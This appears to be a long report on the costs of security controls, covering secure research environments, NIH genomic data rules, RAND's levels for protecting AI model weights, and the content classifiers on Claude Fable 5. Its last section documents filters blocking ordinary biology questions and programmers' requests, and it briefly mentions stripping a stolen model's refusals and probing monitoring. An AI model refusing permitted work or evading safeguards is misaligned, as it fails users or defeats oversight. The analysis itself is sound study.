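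Every working day from then on, she must use a computer on which she has no administrator rights, in an office open only to known researchers. She can't connect from home, even through her university's VPN (which links a distant computer to the university's network). While visiting a partner university, she can continue her work only if that university has a suitable office on a linked network.

Installing software may cause another wait. The environment keeps its own copies of common packages for languages such as R and Python, but at Tier 3 it includes only those on an approved list. If a researcher needs to bring in her own script, she uploads it to a holding area and immediately loses access to it. She can open it inside the environment only after the project's lead researcher and an independent referee have reviewed it. She can type in a one-line correction directly, but a new program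 has to go through the same review.

The lead researcher may have to return to an earlier stage if she changes the research question. If she adds data on income, or analyses the existing records for a different purpose, everyone involved has to reconsider how sensitive the project is. She can avoid some of this by describing likely additions at the start. This affects exploratory research more than studies with a fixed plan, because nobody can list in advance the questions the first results will raise.

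Arenas and colleagues do not report how long any of these steps take. They recommend managing every request through one web application with a database, and an environment that does this could easily record the times.

### Checking the table

Once the analyst has her results, she waits one last time, for permission to publish them. She puts a table of them in an output folder with the script that produced it, so that the people checking it can see how she derived each number. Arenas and colleagues do not think a spreadsheet is good enough for this. The lead researcher, the referee and the data owner's representative must normally agree that the table is safe to publish. If the owner approved that kind of table at the start, the lead researcher and the referee can release it without asking the owner again.

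A table with no names can still reveal information about a person. Suppose one cell shows a single patient aged 80 to 84 in a small district. A neighbour who knows that this patient has the heart condition could learn from the table that she went back to hospital. Two tables that look harmless separately can cause the same problem together. If one covers 58 patients and the other covers all but one of them, subtracting the second from the first reveals the missing patient's result. The checker therefore has to consider earlier releases as well as the new table.

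Statistical models are harder to check than tables. A referee can read all 40 cells of a table but can't inspect a neural network's learned parameters in a comparable way. Arenas and colleagues warn that a network trained on personal data may leak some of it. They cite European guidance for frequency tables and common models such as linear regression, but in 2019 they knew of none for more complex methods such as random forests.

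Software cannot yet do all of this work. *All of Us*, a large American health research programme, forbids researchers to download detailed records of individual participants from its online workbench. According to Digital Health Insights, federal auditors were able to start such a download by ticking a box to say they understood the policy. The operators relied on warnings and on monitoring afterwards, and acknowledged that their system could not automatically distinguish harmless results from participants' records. Filters on biology questions to AI models have a similar problem.

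Monitoring downloads instead of reviewing each file first spares researchers a wait for every table, but it can detect a copy only after it has left the environment. Auditors from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) recommended a control to prevent such downloads, or another measure to compensate for its absence. HHS OIG marked the recommendation as implemented on 17 April 2026. A system could use both methods, quickly releasing small tables of a previously approved kind and sending unusual files to a person for review.

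### Five levels of sensitivity

Much of the analyst's trouble comes from Tier 3. Arenas and colleagues defined five tiers so that projects with less sensitive data would face fewer restrictions. Their recommendations for the lowest two tiers are nearly the same.

| | Tiers 0 and 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical data | Public data, or data meant for publication | Records with names replaced by codes, where identification is very unlikely | Personal data, or records that someone might re-identify | Data that could endanger people if disclosed |
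| Where users work | Anywhere | Anywhere, through the institution's network | A restricted office | A locked-down room |
| Their computer | Any | Any | Managed by the institution | Managed by the institution |
| Internet inside | Yes | No | No | No |
| Software packages | Straight from the internet | A full copy, at most six weeks old | An approved list | An approved list |
| Copying and pasting out | Allowed | Forbidden but not blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

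The tiers also assume different threats. At Tier 2, the main dangers are researchers who get around the rules for convenience and a mistaken belief that nobody can identify the people in the data. Tier 3 should withstand competent individual hackers and most criminals. Tier 4 is for data that foreign governments or serious organised crime might target.

The lead researcher and the data owner's representative assign the tier by working separately through the same flowchart. The referee does the same for anything likely to be Tier 2 or above. Arenas and colleagues added the referee because the other two have opposite incentives. The owner is hardly affected by the time lost to excessive restrictions and can blame slow results on the research team, while the researchers bear less of the risk if the restrictions are too weak.

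They classify the planned work as a whole instead of each dataset, since harmless data can produce sensitive results. For example, an analysis of public social media posts might produce a list of people who seem to have an undiagnosed neurological condition. Conversely, a team can replace patients' names with codes in a Tier 3 environment, then do most of its analysis at Tier 2, where the analyst could use her own laptop at home and choose from nearly all the usual software packages.

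Handling all data at a single strict security level would slow researchers down, and Arenas and colleagues add that some would decline to join a project. They also think it would make the data less safe. If people regard the rules as pointless, some will copy data to their own devices without meaning harm, which they call a "workaround breach". Others may avoid the secure environment, and academics have enough independence to do so even when their university forbids it.

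This fits what Adams and Sasse found with passwords, but Arenas and colleagues don't report how many breaches came from workarounds. Their argument is strongest for research groups that collected their own data and can keep it on an ordinary laptop. It is weaker when the owner has uploaded the only available copy into the environment, because the analyst can't quietly move the work elsewhere. She can only photograph her screen or abandon the project. In that case, a strict environment may waste her time without making the data less safe.

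The paper's design also leans towards caution. The paper recommends placing almost all new data in Tier 3 at first, even if the owner thinks the data could be public. If the three people can't agree on a tier but decide to go ahead, it recommends using the highest one proposed. The Turing Institute's own remote desktop was stricter than the paper recommended, blocking copying and pasting from Tier 2 upwards. Tiers therefore save time only if a project moves to a lower tier quickly. That depends partly on referees, who are unpaid volunteers, though a programme manager can step in if none is available.

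### The NIH rule on genomic data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets approved researchers analyse human genomic data on their own institutions' computers. This gives researchers more freedom than a central secure environment would, but the data's security depends on each institution's systems. NIH announced a stricter security standard for these systems on 25 July 2024, and it took effect on 25 January 2025.

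Researchers must now attest that the systems they use to store or access the data meet NIST SP 800-171. NIST wrote this standard for sensitive but unclassified government information held outside federal systems, and has separate guidance for supercomputers. The rule covers 20 repositories, according to the University of Michigan's *NIH Issues Update on Genomic Data Sharing*. It applies to new agreements from the effective date and to older ones when they are renewed. It also applies whether or not NIH funds the researcher and extends to commercial cloud services, according to NIH wording reproduced by the University of Maryland, Baltimore.

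The researcher signs for systems that she usually doesn't run, so Michigan tells its staff to consult the university's IT department first. The University of Kentucky's *Extracted Questions and Answers from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025) records a warning from NIH that misleading statements could lead to action against the researcher and the institution. A researcher who is careful with her own files still faces that risk, because someone else may have configured the server badly.

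Universities asked NIH to extend the deadline, and NIH refused, according to *Summary of Recent Significant Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) by COGR, an association of American research institutions. The summary reports that an institution that has done its best can still count as compliant if it compares its systems with the standard (or with the similar ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002), identifies the gaps and writes a plan to close them. NIH sets no fixed deadline for completing the plan, according to the University of Kentucky's *Genomic Data Management*, as long as the institution does not delay unreasonably.

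This concession probably kept many researchers from losing access in January 2025. It also allows attestations for systems with known weaknesses, so the number of attestations would be a poor measure of how much security improved.

COGR calls the costs "substantial", especially for institutions with no compliant system, and tells lead researchers to include them in grant budgets, but it gives no figure. Washington University in St. Louis had its shared research computing facility assessed so that researchers could keep using it. According to Kentucky's notes, software containers need a standard configuration and a scan for known flaws before they handle the data. The costs to users would be clearer if universities published how many projects had to move to another system and how long each move took.

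According to Kentucky, NIH said it chose the standard because it matches controls already in use across government. The broader reasons are privacy and national security. NIH (2025) said in a September 2025 notice that it wanted to protect research participants and stop foreign adversaries from misusing Americans' health data.

According to GAO, NIH confirmed several kinds of violations between July 2018 and May 2024, including compromised servers, access by unapproved users, research outside the approved purpose and failure to remove identifiers. The new standard should help most with compromised servers and may help with unapproved users. It does much less about approved researchers who use the data for an unapproved study, which a secure environment with supervised exports is more likely to detect. GAO also found that NIH had no procedures for comprehensively monitoring researchers' compliance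 and recommended that it develop some.

### Further NIH changes to October 2026

In April 2025, NIH barred institutions in "countries of concern" from its controlled data. Its September 2025 notice set common standards for repositories, which must meet the security requirements by 25 February 2026. The standards move some of the work from researchers to repositories, and standard application procedures could save time for anyone who uses several repositories.

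NIH (2025) proposed a larger change in December, and consultation closed on 18 March 2026. The draft would require controlled access for many more kinds of human data from NIH-supported research, including protein data, personal health data and images of the face or head. Researchers could share such data openly only if participants explicitly consented and the institution had confirmed that the risk was very low, or if federal law or an international agreement provided for open sharing. NIH expected the change to increase demand for controlled storage. More researchers would presumably have to apply for data that they can now download.

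The same draft would remove some duplication. Individual NIH institutes could no longer add their own requirements to the genomic policy, and universities could let bodies other than ethics boards review data submissions. FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, asked NIH to clarify institutions' responsibilities (Randolph, 2026, *FASEB Responds to Proposed NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy*). In April 2026, the programme of NIH's *2026 Extramural Community Days* (2026) still included NIST SP 800-171, along with a newer topic, requirements for proving users' identities.

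### Indiana University's secure default

In 2007, Indiana University made protection for health data the default for everyone using its research clusters and storage, according to *Security standards compliance and ease of use of high performance computing systems* (Link, Shankar and colleagues, 2021). The systems followed the requirements of HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information. Link and colleagues report a "drastic increase" in use by clinical researchers.

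The abstract gives no numbers, so "drastic" could describe a rise from five users to 50 or from 500 to 1,000. Link and colleagues were also assessing their own university's policy. But an increase is plausible, because a stricter standard removes an obstacle for clinical researchers with identifiable records. They need a machine that is allowed to hold those records, and may be unable to use an ordinary cluster however fast it is.

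Indiana's experience can be reconciled with the argument against one security level for everybody if most of the extra work falls on the people who run the machine. HIPAA requires safeguards such as access controls and records of who used the data, but it does not require a centre to cut researchers off from the internet or inspect every table they export. An astronomer on the same cluster might hardly notice these safeguards. If Indiana had applied Tier 3 to all its users, she would have had to work from a restricted office.

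It is harder to tell whether the security level itself attracted clinical researchers. The university may have offered them more help at the same time, such as staff to explain the rules or prepare ethics board paperwork. Clinical research also produced much more genetic data after 2007 as sequencing became cheaper, so use might have risen anyway.

Comparing Indiana with similar universities that kept ordinary clusters would help separate the effect of the policy from general growth in data. Records of which new users asked for help, and when, would give some idea of how much the support mattered. Indiana later raised its default to "FISMA Low", the lowest of the three security levels for US federal systems. If clinical use jumped in 2007 but not after that upgrade, the likely explanation is that researchers needed permission to use the machine and cared little about additional security.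 Link and colleagues recommend FISMA Low as the minimum for large American clusters, but that pattern would support only the earlier, HIPAA-based default.

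## Protecting model weights inside AI companies

A secure environment for health records can work because most researchers only need to take away a table or chart. AI companies want to protect model weights in much the same way, by keeping them on guarded machines and controlling what leaves. But their own researchers train the weights, copy them to test changes and inspect them to learn how the model works, often every day.

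The American research organisation RAND (2024) lists five settings in which a company has to protect model weights from theft: training, research, internal use, the service it sells, and copies running on other organisations' machines. RAND cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who stole the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per 750 words.

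*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with one of the report's authors. Nevo says a thief could also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. He uses a calculation to show why the number of employees with access matters. Suppose a company is 98% confident that each of 50 employees would never leak the weights. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is about 64%. This assumes the employees act independently, and a 2% risk per employee may be too pessimistic. But even at 0.5% each, the chance of a leak would be about 22%.

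Some of the experts RAND consulted thought that weights could not be secure unless the company limited access to a few tens of people. Others thought that cutting access this far was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it. The attackers' resources in the table come from RAND's definitions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reproduces these definitions.

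| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources, at most | Typical new controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Two-factor login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; or an employee's access | Approval by several people, software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
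| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on output, only approved software, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, the standard that NIH now requires for human genomic data, and is meant to reduce the number of employees who could steal the weights. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the lower levels do. The company has to remove software and connections until its security staff can check everything that remains, often by hand.

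RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible" in 2024. Some of the equipment it required did not exist, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. SL5 would also put security ahead of keeping the service running, so engineers could not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to diagnose a critical fault.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on the higher levels ranged from the view that SL3 is enough against any attacker to the view that no system can do much to hinder the most capable states. The table's rows for SL3 to SL5 are therefore a compromise between these opinions, and a company that paid for SL4 could not be sure of getting the protection the table describes.

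### Isolated machines and signed code

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, wants them to be able to reach the highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), would disconnect the whole research network from the internet. Smaller "Weight Enclaves" inside that network would hold the weights of the most sensitive models.

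Under the draft, anyone using the network would work in a shielded room, normally windowless, with no wireless devices. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance would need a continuous escort. These rules cover remote offices as well as data centres. A company that gave the clearance to only a few people would therefore need escorts for much of its ordinary research.

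The draft also bans interactive coding inside the enclaves and requires all code to be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs there. This would particularly affect interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings and need direct access to its weights. In a hypothetical case where approval takes two hours and each test takes five minutes, a researcher who revises her code after each result could complete at most three tests in an eight-hour day. She could submit several versions together, but only if she already knew which changes she wanted to try.

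Thiergart and colleagues try to limit this burden by letting researchers run unreviewed code in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network. Someone testing an idea on a small model could still work quickly. The same arrangement would let AI models write and run experiments without a person reviewing every line.

Bringing data in would also take longer. The draft requires automated screening of all incoming data for material that could corrupt a model or bypass its restrictions, and human review of anything flagged. A safety researcher importing a collection of known jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's restrictions) would presumably trigger the screening every time. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem, so this control could delay legitimate work and still miss a capable attacker.

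### Approval and restricted software

Two-person approval prevents a dishonest employee, or a thief with one employee's credentials, from copying the weights alone. In Nevo's example, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of the 50 employees would leak the weights, but about a 26% chance that at least two would, and they would still have to find each other and agree to cooperate. Two-person approval therefore reduces the risk considerably without taking away anyone's access.

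The burden depends on which actions need approval. A researcher who needs a colleague's consent only to move a complete copy of the weights may go months without asking, but one who needs it for every experiment will often wait for someone who is asleep or in a meeting. Colleagues who receive dozens of requests a day may also start approving them without reading them, which would remove much of the protection.

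Companies can avoid many of these requests by giving researchers a restricted interface. Researchers can use it to question the model or fine-tune it on new examples, but they can't read the weights. RAND thinks such interfaces could greatly ease the conflict between security and productivity, because most uses don't need full access.

Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, could also help protect weights without changing researchers' routines much. In mid-2024, RAND's experts strongly supported it but considered it unready for production use. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. For example, some of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell processors depends on a separate processor in the host computer, and commercial designs generally don't defend against physical attacks on the hardware.

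Restrictions on software are harder to hide from users. AI researchers rely on many outside packages, and an attacker who corrupts one may get into every company that installs it. At SL4, a company allows only approved programs, so a researcher who finds a useful new package has to wait for a review or write her own version. Her version may contain flaws that would already have been fixed in a widely used package.

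### Limiting how much data can leave

An egress limit slows the theft of model weights because the weights are so large. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 TB and the protected network can send out only 10 GB a day. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 200 days to copy them, compared with about 27 minutes over an unrestricted 10 Gbit/s link. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, the limit applies however the attacker got in.

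The same limit applies to legitimate research. A researcher who wants to send 200 GB of results to another site has to wait 20 days, even if nobody else is using the allowance. Ten researchers with 200 GB each would need to export 2 TB, as much as the thief, so a cap on volume would delay them just as long.

But she may not need to send all of it. If the company provides enough computers and software inside the protected network, she can analyse the 200 GB there and send out a 20 MB set of charts and tables. Sending those would take about three minutes, even if the company spread the allowance evenly over the day. But if she needs software that is outside the network, or a collaborator outside it needs the raw results, the limit delays her by weeks.

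A strict limit may make it impossible to train a model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues would require any transfer above the enclave's limit to travel on encrypted physical media, and they speculate that sites might exchange updates on disks once a day. Two sites that exchanged 2 TB a day would need 200 times the allowance in the example, so couriers would have to carry the data on disks. The company would then need an accurate inventory of those disks, which Los Alamos found difficult to keep even without daily deliveries.

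A company also has to send answers to its customers. A 1,000-word answer is about 6 kB, so a limit of 10 GB a day would allow about 1.7 million of them. A popular service might need more, but *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* shows that text compresses very well, and weights are generally harder to compress. If compression reduced the text to a quarter of its size, the company could cut the limit to 2.5 GB a day and still send the same answers. Stealing the weights would then take 800 days, or 400 if the thief halved their size.

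The paper also proposes stricter limits for more capable models. The most capable would send only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply. This could make theft extremely slow, but customers might get worse replies whenever the weaker model sent the wrong questions.

Even 200 days may not be long enough to detect a theft. Nevo describes the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, in which intruders had about 14 months of undetected access to government and company networks. A thief who used a company's entire allowance would probably attract attention, because legitimate traffic would stop. Using a tenth of it would be less conspicuous, but copying 2 TB at that rate would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. Egress limits therefore work best together with monitoring. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*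 (2025) similarly aims to stretch covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

A long delay would make stolen weights less valuable to a commercial rival, since newer models would have overtaken them. Nevo would find the delay less reassuring, because he worries mainly about someone using a model to do something terrible, and an old model could still be capable enough for that.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought companies could introduce them without significantly restricting legitimate use, while others expected them to harm users severely and provide little protection. The experts may have disagreed partly because they were imagining different kinds of work. Output limits would not significantly restrict a researcher who exports charts, but they would severely hamper a team training one model at two distant sites and do little to protect that model.

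### Ideas are harder to protect than files

An egress limit cannot protect a training method that someone can explain in a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such techniques and know-how "algorithmic insights". A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but an insight may be in code, documents, chat messages and employees' heads. Participants in RAND's expert workshop said that even the attention mechanism, the idea behind most modern language models, could have leaked through a conversation at a party.

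These ideas are valuable because they reduce the computing power needed to build a good model. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights are ready to run, whereas a thief needs computers and skilled engineers to use a stolen idea. But the thief can reuse the idea in every later model.

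Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection for insights, parallel to those for weights, and base them mainly on need-to-know groups. At the second level, researchers share sensitive work only with teams that need it. The third introduces formal groups with member lists, code names and separate confidentiality agreements, and the company's login system enforces the boundaries. The fourth adds separate encryption for each group. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups.

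A hypothetical laboratory with 100 researchers has 4,950 pairs of people who could discuss their work. If it divides them into five groups of 20, only 950 pairs can still talk freely, about 81% fewer. The real loss would be smaller because people mostly talk to their own team. Still, a researcher might spend a month on an idea without knowing that another group had already tried it and failed. Dividing the laboratory would also protect it, because a spy in one group would learn only that group's secrets.

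The company would also have to restrict its AI tools, because an internal coding assistant that can read all the company's code may reveal one group's methods to another. The fourth level bans coding assistants that run on outside servers, so researchers would need local ones, which might be less capable.

Protecting ideas also affects employees' lives outside the laboratory, because they still know the ideas when they go home. Controls on weights mainly affect people while they are using the weights. The third level of protection for ideas bans personal devices for AI research and restricts screenshots and copying and pasting. The fourth allows remote work only from approved fixed locations, limits international travel and requires employees to report some relationships. The fifth bans remote work on protected insights and includes living quarters on site.

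Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect that, at the two highest levels, protecting insights would conflict with productivity more than protecting weights would. They say a company could reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights. It would then accept that some ideas will leak and reserve its most disruptive controls for the weights.

### How far companies have gone

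In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were between finishing SL2 and firmly reaching SL3. She thought a few might have begun work on SL4, while some were much further behind. This was her own estimate, not an audit, and it is more than a year old. As co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, she was in contact with the companies, but she was also arguing that they needed to do more.

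According to Thiergart, researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, although she expected this to become less common. RAND would forbid the practice from SL2 upwards. Researchers without a local copy may find it harder to work while travelling, but a good connection to the company's servers should remove most of the inconvenience. Keeping weights off laptops is therefore one of the less disruptive security improvements a company can make.

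Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the task force's 2026 draft. This doesn't mean their companies have adopted its rules, and the draft says contributors may not endorse all of it. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and hardware, so a company could support the plan long before its researchers noticed any change.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, describes AI companies tightening security gradually. He says some admit they cannot yet stop sophisticated state attackers but are working towards it, while others do not aim to. He expects companies to do as much as they think they can afford, but believes this will not be enough to stop such attackers from stealing extremely powerful systems.

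### Can companies afford strong security?

People who doubt that companies can bear the burden of protecting model weights against states worry more about the combined effect of the controls than about any single one. A researcher might wait for permission to run an experiment, wait again to install a program, and then find that she can't export the results. She would also have fewer colleagues to ask for help. If security staff kept interrupting her work, she might move to a competitor.

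Safety research could suffer more than other research because so much of it involves testing the newest models, whose problems older models may not share. Researchers look for ways to get round a model's monitoring, or try different training methods to see whether its behaviour improves. Interpretability researchers may also need to export large amounts of data about a model's internal workings, and a reviewer could reasonably suspect that the data would reveal the weights. A company that protected its model this way might understand the model's dangers less well.

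Brundage accepts that the drawbacks are serious. He says no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure that slowed research by 50% would be untenable. The 50% is hypothetical, not his estimate of how much strong security would slow research. He thinks most individual measures have a much smaller effect, though introducing all of them at once would be very disruptive.

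He recommends protecting less, because he expects most algorithmic secrets to be too burdensome to keep. But he thinks companies can protect the weights of their most capable models. Weights are very large, and almost all uses of a model, even by researchers, can go through an interface that never releases the weights. A company could apply the strictest controls only to the models that need them and leave its other research alone.

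He compares weights with the private keys that secure internet commerce. Companies successfully guard keys whose theft could cost billions of dollars, while billions of people benefit from them every day without direct access. The comparison supports a restricted interface, but those keys are used for only a few fixed operations. AI researchers constantly change what they do with weights, so their interface must allow far more operations, and each new one may give an attacker another way in.

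Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much research needs direct access to weights. If a share *s* of research time needs it, and the controls make that work take *k* times as long, then

*total research time = original time × (1 + s × (k − 1))*

As an invented example, suppose 20% of a company's research needs direct access to model weights and takes three times as long under the new controls. Research then takes 40% longer overall. If better interfaces reduce the share that needs direct access to 5%, it takes only 10% longer. The delay would vary widely between teams, because an interpretability group that worked directly with weights all day would still take three times as long.

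The formula supports Brundage's narrower target. Need-to-know groups, travel restrictions and bans on outside software affect nearly everyone, so *s* is close to 100%. Thiergart similarly said that government-style separation of information would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She still wants them to reach SL5, using new methods where government practice doesn't suit them.

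Protecting only the weights would leave other dangers. An egress limit doesn't restrict incoming data, so an attacker who can't steal a model might still sabotage it by corrupting its training data. A rival might train its own model on the answers the company sells, although Brundage doubts that this would always produce an equally good copy. These dangers are reasons to add other defences, but protecting the weights is still worthwhile. Even security that stops criminals but not the most capable states would reduce the number of people who could misuse a stolen model.

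On their own, companies will probably spend too little on this protection. Brundage points out that a theft might never become public, in which case it could harm users and national security without directly harming the company. The same problem arises when a cluster user considers only her own losses from a stolen password. Brundage wants governments to help pay for research into confidential computing and secure interfaces, and companies to share what they learn. That would lower the cost for each company and reduce the advantage of a competitor that spent less on security.

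Estimates of the slowdown are still judgements, not measurements. Thiergart gives no figure for the costs she calls prohibitive, and RAND's experts differed widely on how costly the strictest measures would be. A company could measure much of the effect by recording how long similar experiments take from proposal to result, before and after it introduces a control. It would also need to count the experiments that researchers abandon.

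## Claude Fable 5's content filters and the scientists and programmers they stopped

A company that protects its model weights from theft still has to control what customers do with the model. On 9 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released one new model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 had some of those filters removed, and at first only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

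Anthropic considered Fable 5 more capable than any model it had previously offered the public. A lawyer revising a contract would rarely trigger its content filters, but the filters sent most questions about biology or chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model.

### From request to answer

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers screen everything Fable reads, including the user's message, stored memories, files, web search results and material from connected services. A programmer who asks Fable to sort a folder could therefore have her request blocked because of a file she has never opened.

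A classifier can block Fable's answer before it starts or partway through. In the Claude apps, an Opus model then answers the same request by default, and the app notifies the user of the switch. The rest of the conversation stays with Opus unless she switches back. Switching back may not help, because the text that triggered the block is often still in the conversation. If she turns off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation until she edits the message or chooses another model.

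Developers who connect their own software to Fable have to set up the fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that without it, a blocked request returns a normal response marked "refusal" instead of an error. A program that checks only for errors may therefore continue with an empty answer. Even with a fallback, the program gets a refusal if the weaker model is overloaded.

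Anthropic charges for some of the requests it blocks:

| What the classifier looks for | Harmless work it may also block | Charge if the block comes before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | Ordinary security work | No |
| Help with causing biological harm | Life-science research | Yes |
| Help with building competing AI models | Machine-learning work | Yes |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Prompts that ask for a written "reasoning" section | Yes |

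If a block interrupts an answer, the customer pays for the input and the partial answer, whatever the category. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). A biologist who submitted 100,000 tokens of research papers and was blocked would pay $1 without getting an answer, then pay separately for the reply from Opus. Anthropic says it charges for these blocks to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its filters, and that the charged categories have the lowest false-positive rates. Free blocks still count against the customer's request allowance.

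### The rules behind the classifiers

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company updates its biology classifier. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules that separates permitted content from content the classifier should catch. They develop training data from these rules, train the classifier on that data and check that it still catches harmful requests. To change what the classifier allows, they rewrite the rules and retrain it.

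Two Anthropic research papers describe the company's approach to filtering, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The current system, which Anthropic introduced earlier in 2026, catches harmful requests more reliably than the previous one and costs far less to run. The cost matters because the classifiers check every request, including the great majority that have nothing to do with weapons or hacking.

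A more accurate classifier does not help scientists whose subject the rules cover. Anthropic blocks clearly harmful requests, "dual-use" requests that could serve either medicine or weapons, and a safety margin of requests that are very probably harmless. It counts only the safety-margin blocks as false positives. If a vaccine researcher's virology question is blocked as dual-use, the block is not a false positive by this definition, even though she is a legitimate user. This may explain why biology has one of the lowest false-positive rates even though Anthropic advises against using Fable for professional biology research.

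### Biology questions at launch

The day after the launch, Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the filter passed the question to a weaker model. By the time Understanding AI published its article, the same question got a normal answer.

An anonymous tester examined the problem more systematically in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and sent each one separately to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Opus answered all 120 questions, while Fable's filters blocked 43.

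| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The filters blocked a question about natural selection in giraffes and another about how long muscles take to replenish one of their energy stores after intense exercise, though neither answer would help anybody build a weapon.

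The overall rate of 36% is a poor guide to ordinary use because it depends on how many biology questions the tester chose. Adding three more subjects like philosophy would have lowered it to 26%. The tester also emphasised that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology. With only 15 questions in each subject, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the tester used the first 15 questions in each collection rather than a random sample.

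The result comes from an unnamed tester who reports only one run. The main finding is still credible. The tester counted blocks automatically, without judging individual answers, and listed the files needed to repeat the test. Anthropic also later said it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

### Short conversations and long tasks

At launch, Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both justified and mistaken blocks. A filter that stopped every biologist could still fit this figure if biology made up less than 5% of sessions.

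The average hides the effect of session length too. If each harmless request has the same chance *p* of causing a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, then

*chance of at least one false alarm in n requests = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose the chance *p* of a false alarm on each request is 0.1%. A conversation of ten requests then has about a 1% chance of a false alarm, and a task of 500 requests has about a 39% chance. Programmers can easily reach 500 requests when they leave a model to work through a large task alone, because each step may be a new request. If 95% of sessions had ten requests and 5% had 500, about 3% of all sessions would have a false alarm. Anthropic could then truthfully report a rate below 5% even though its filters interrupted about 39% of the long tasks.

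The switch to Opus makes the interruption more disruptive because the switch outlasts the request that caused it. If the user never switched back, Opus would handle an average of about 107 of the 500 requests, or 21%, even though each request had only a 0.1% chance of triggering the filter. For software with a fallback set up, Anthropic generally sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. This avoids repeated blocks, but the weaker model also handles requests that the filter would have allowed.

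In practice, false alarms are not independent, because a programming project with a suspicious-looking file may trigger the filter repeatedly while another project of the same length never does. For the same total number of alarms, this clustering would interrupt fewer sessions but make those sessions much harder to finish. Anthropic could make the burden clearer by publishing fallback rates by session length and subject.

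### Programmers with harmless requests

Programmers can trigger a filter even when their work doesn't involve security or biology. Anthropic blocks requests for the model's internal reasoning because competitors can use it to train their own models. The filter can also block common requests from developers, such as asking a model to reason in a scratchpad before answering or to include a "reasoning" field in its output.

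Anthropic recommends no fallback model in these cases, so the developer has to find the offending instruction and change it. The instruction is easy to overlook because it may be in a tool's description instead of the request itself. Once she finds it, she can usually fix the problem simply by asking for a short explanation of the answer, which Anthropic allows.

Ordinary work by machine-learning engineers can also mistakenly trigger the filter against building competing models. Anthropic at first planned to apply this filter without telling users.

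Blocks cause more trouble when several automated agents work on the same job. In the anonymous test, each block appeared in Claude Code as an error that ended the request, and the tester warned that one error could halt the larger job that had made the request. A programmer building a website for a biology department might lose a whole run because one agent read a page about viruses.

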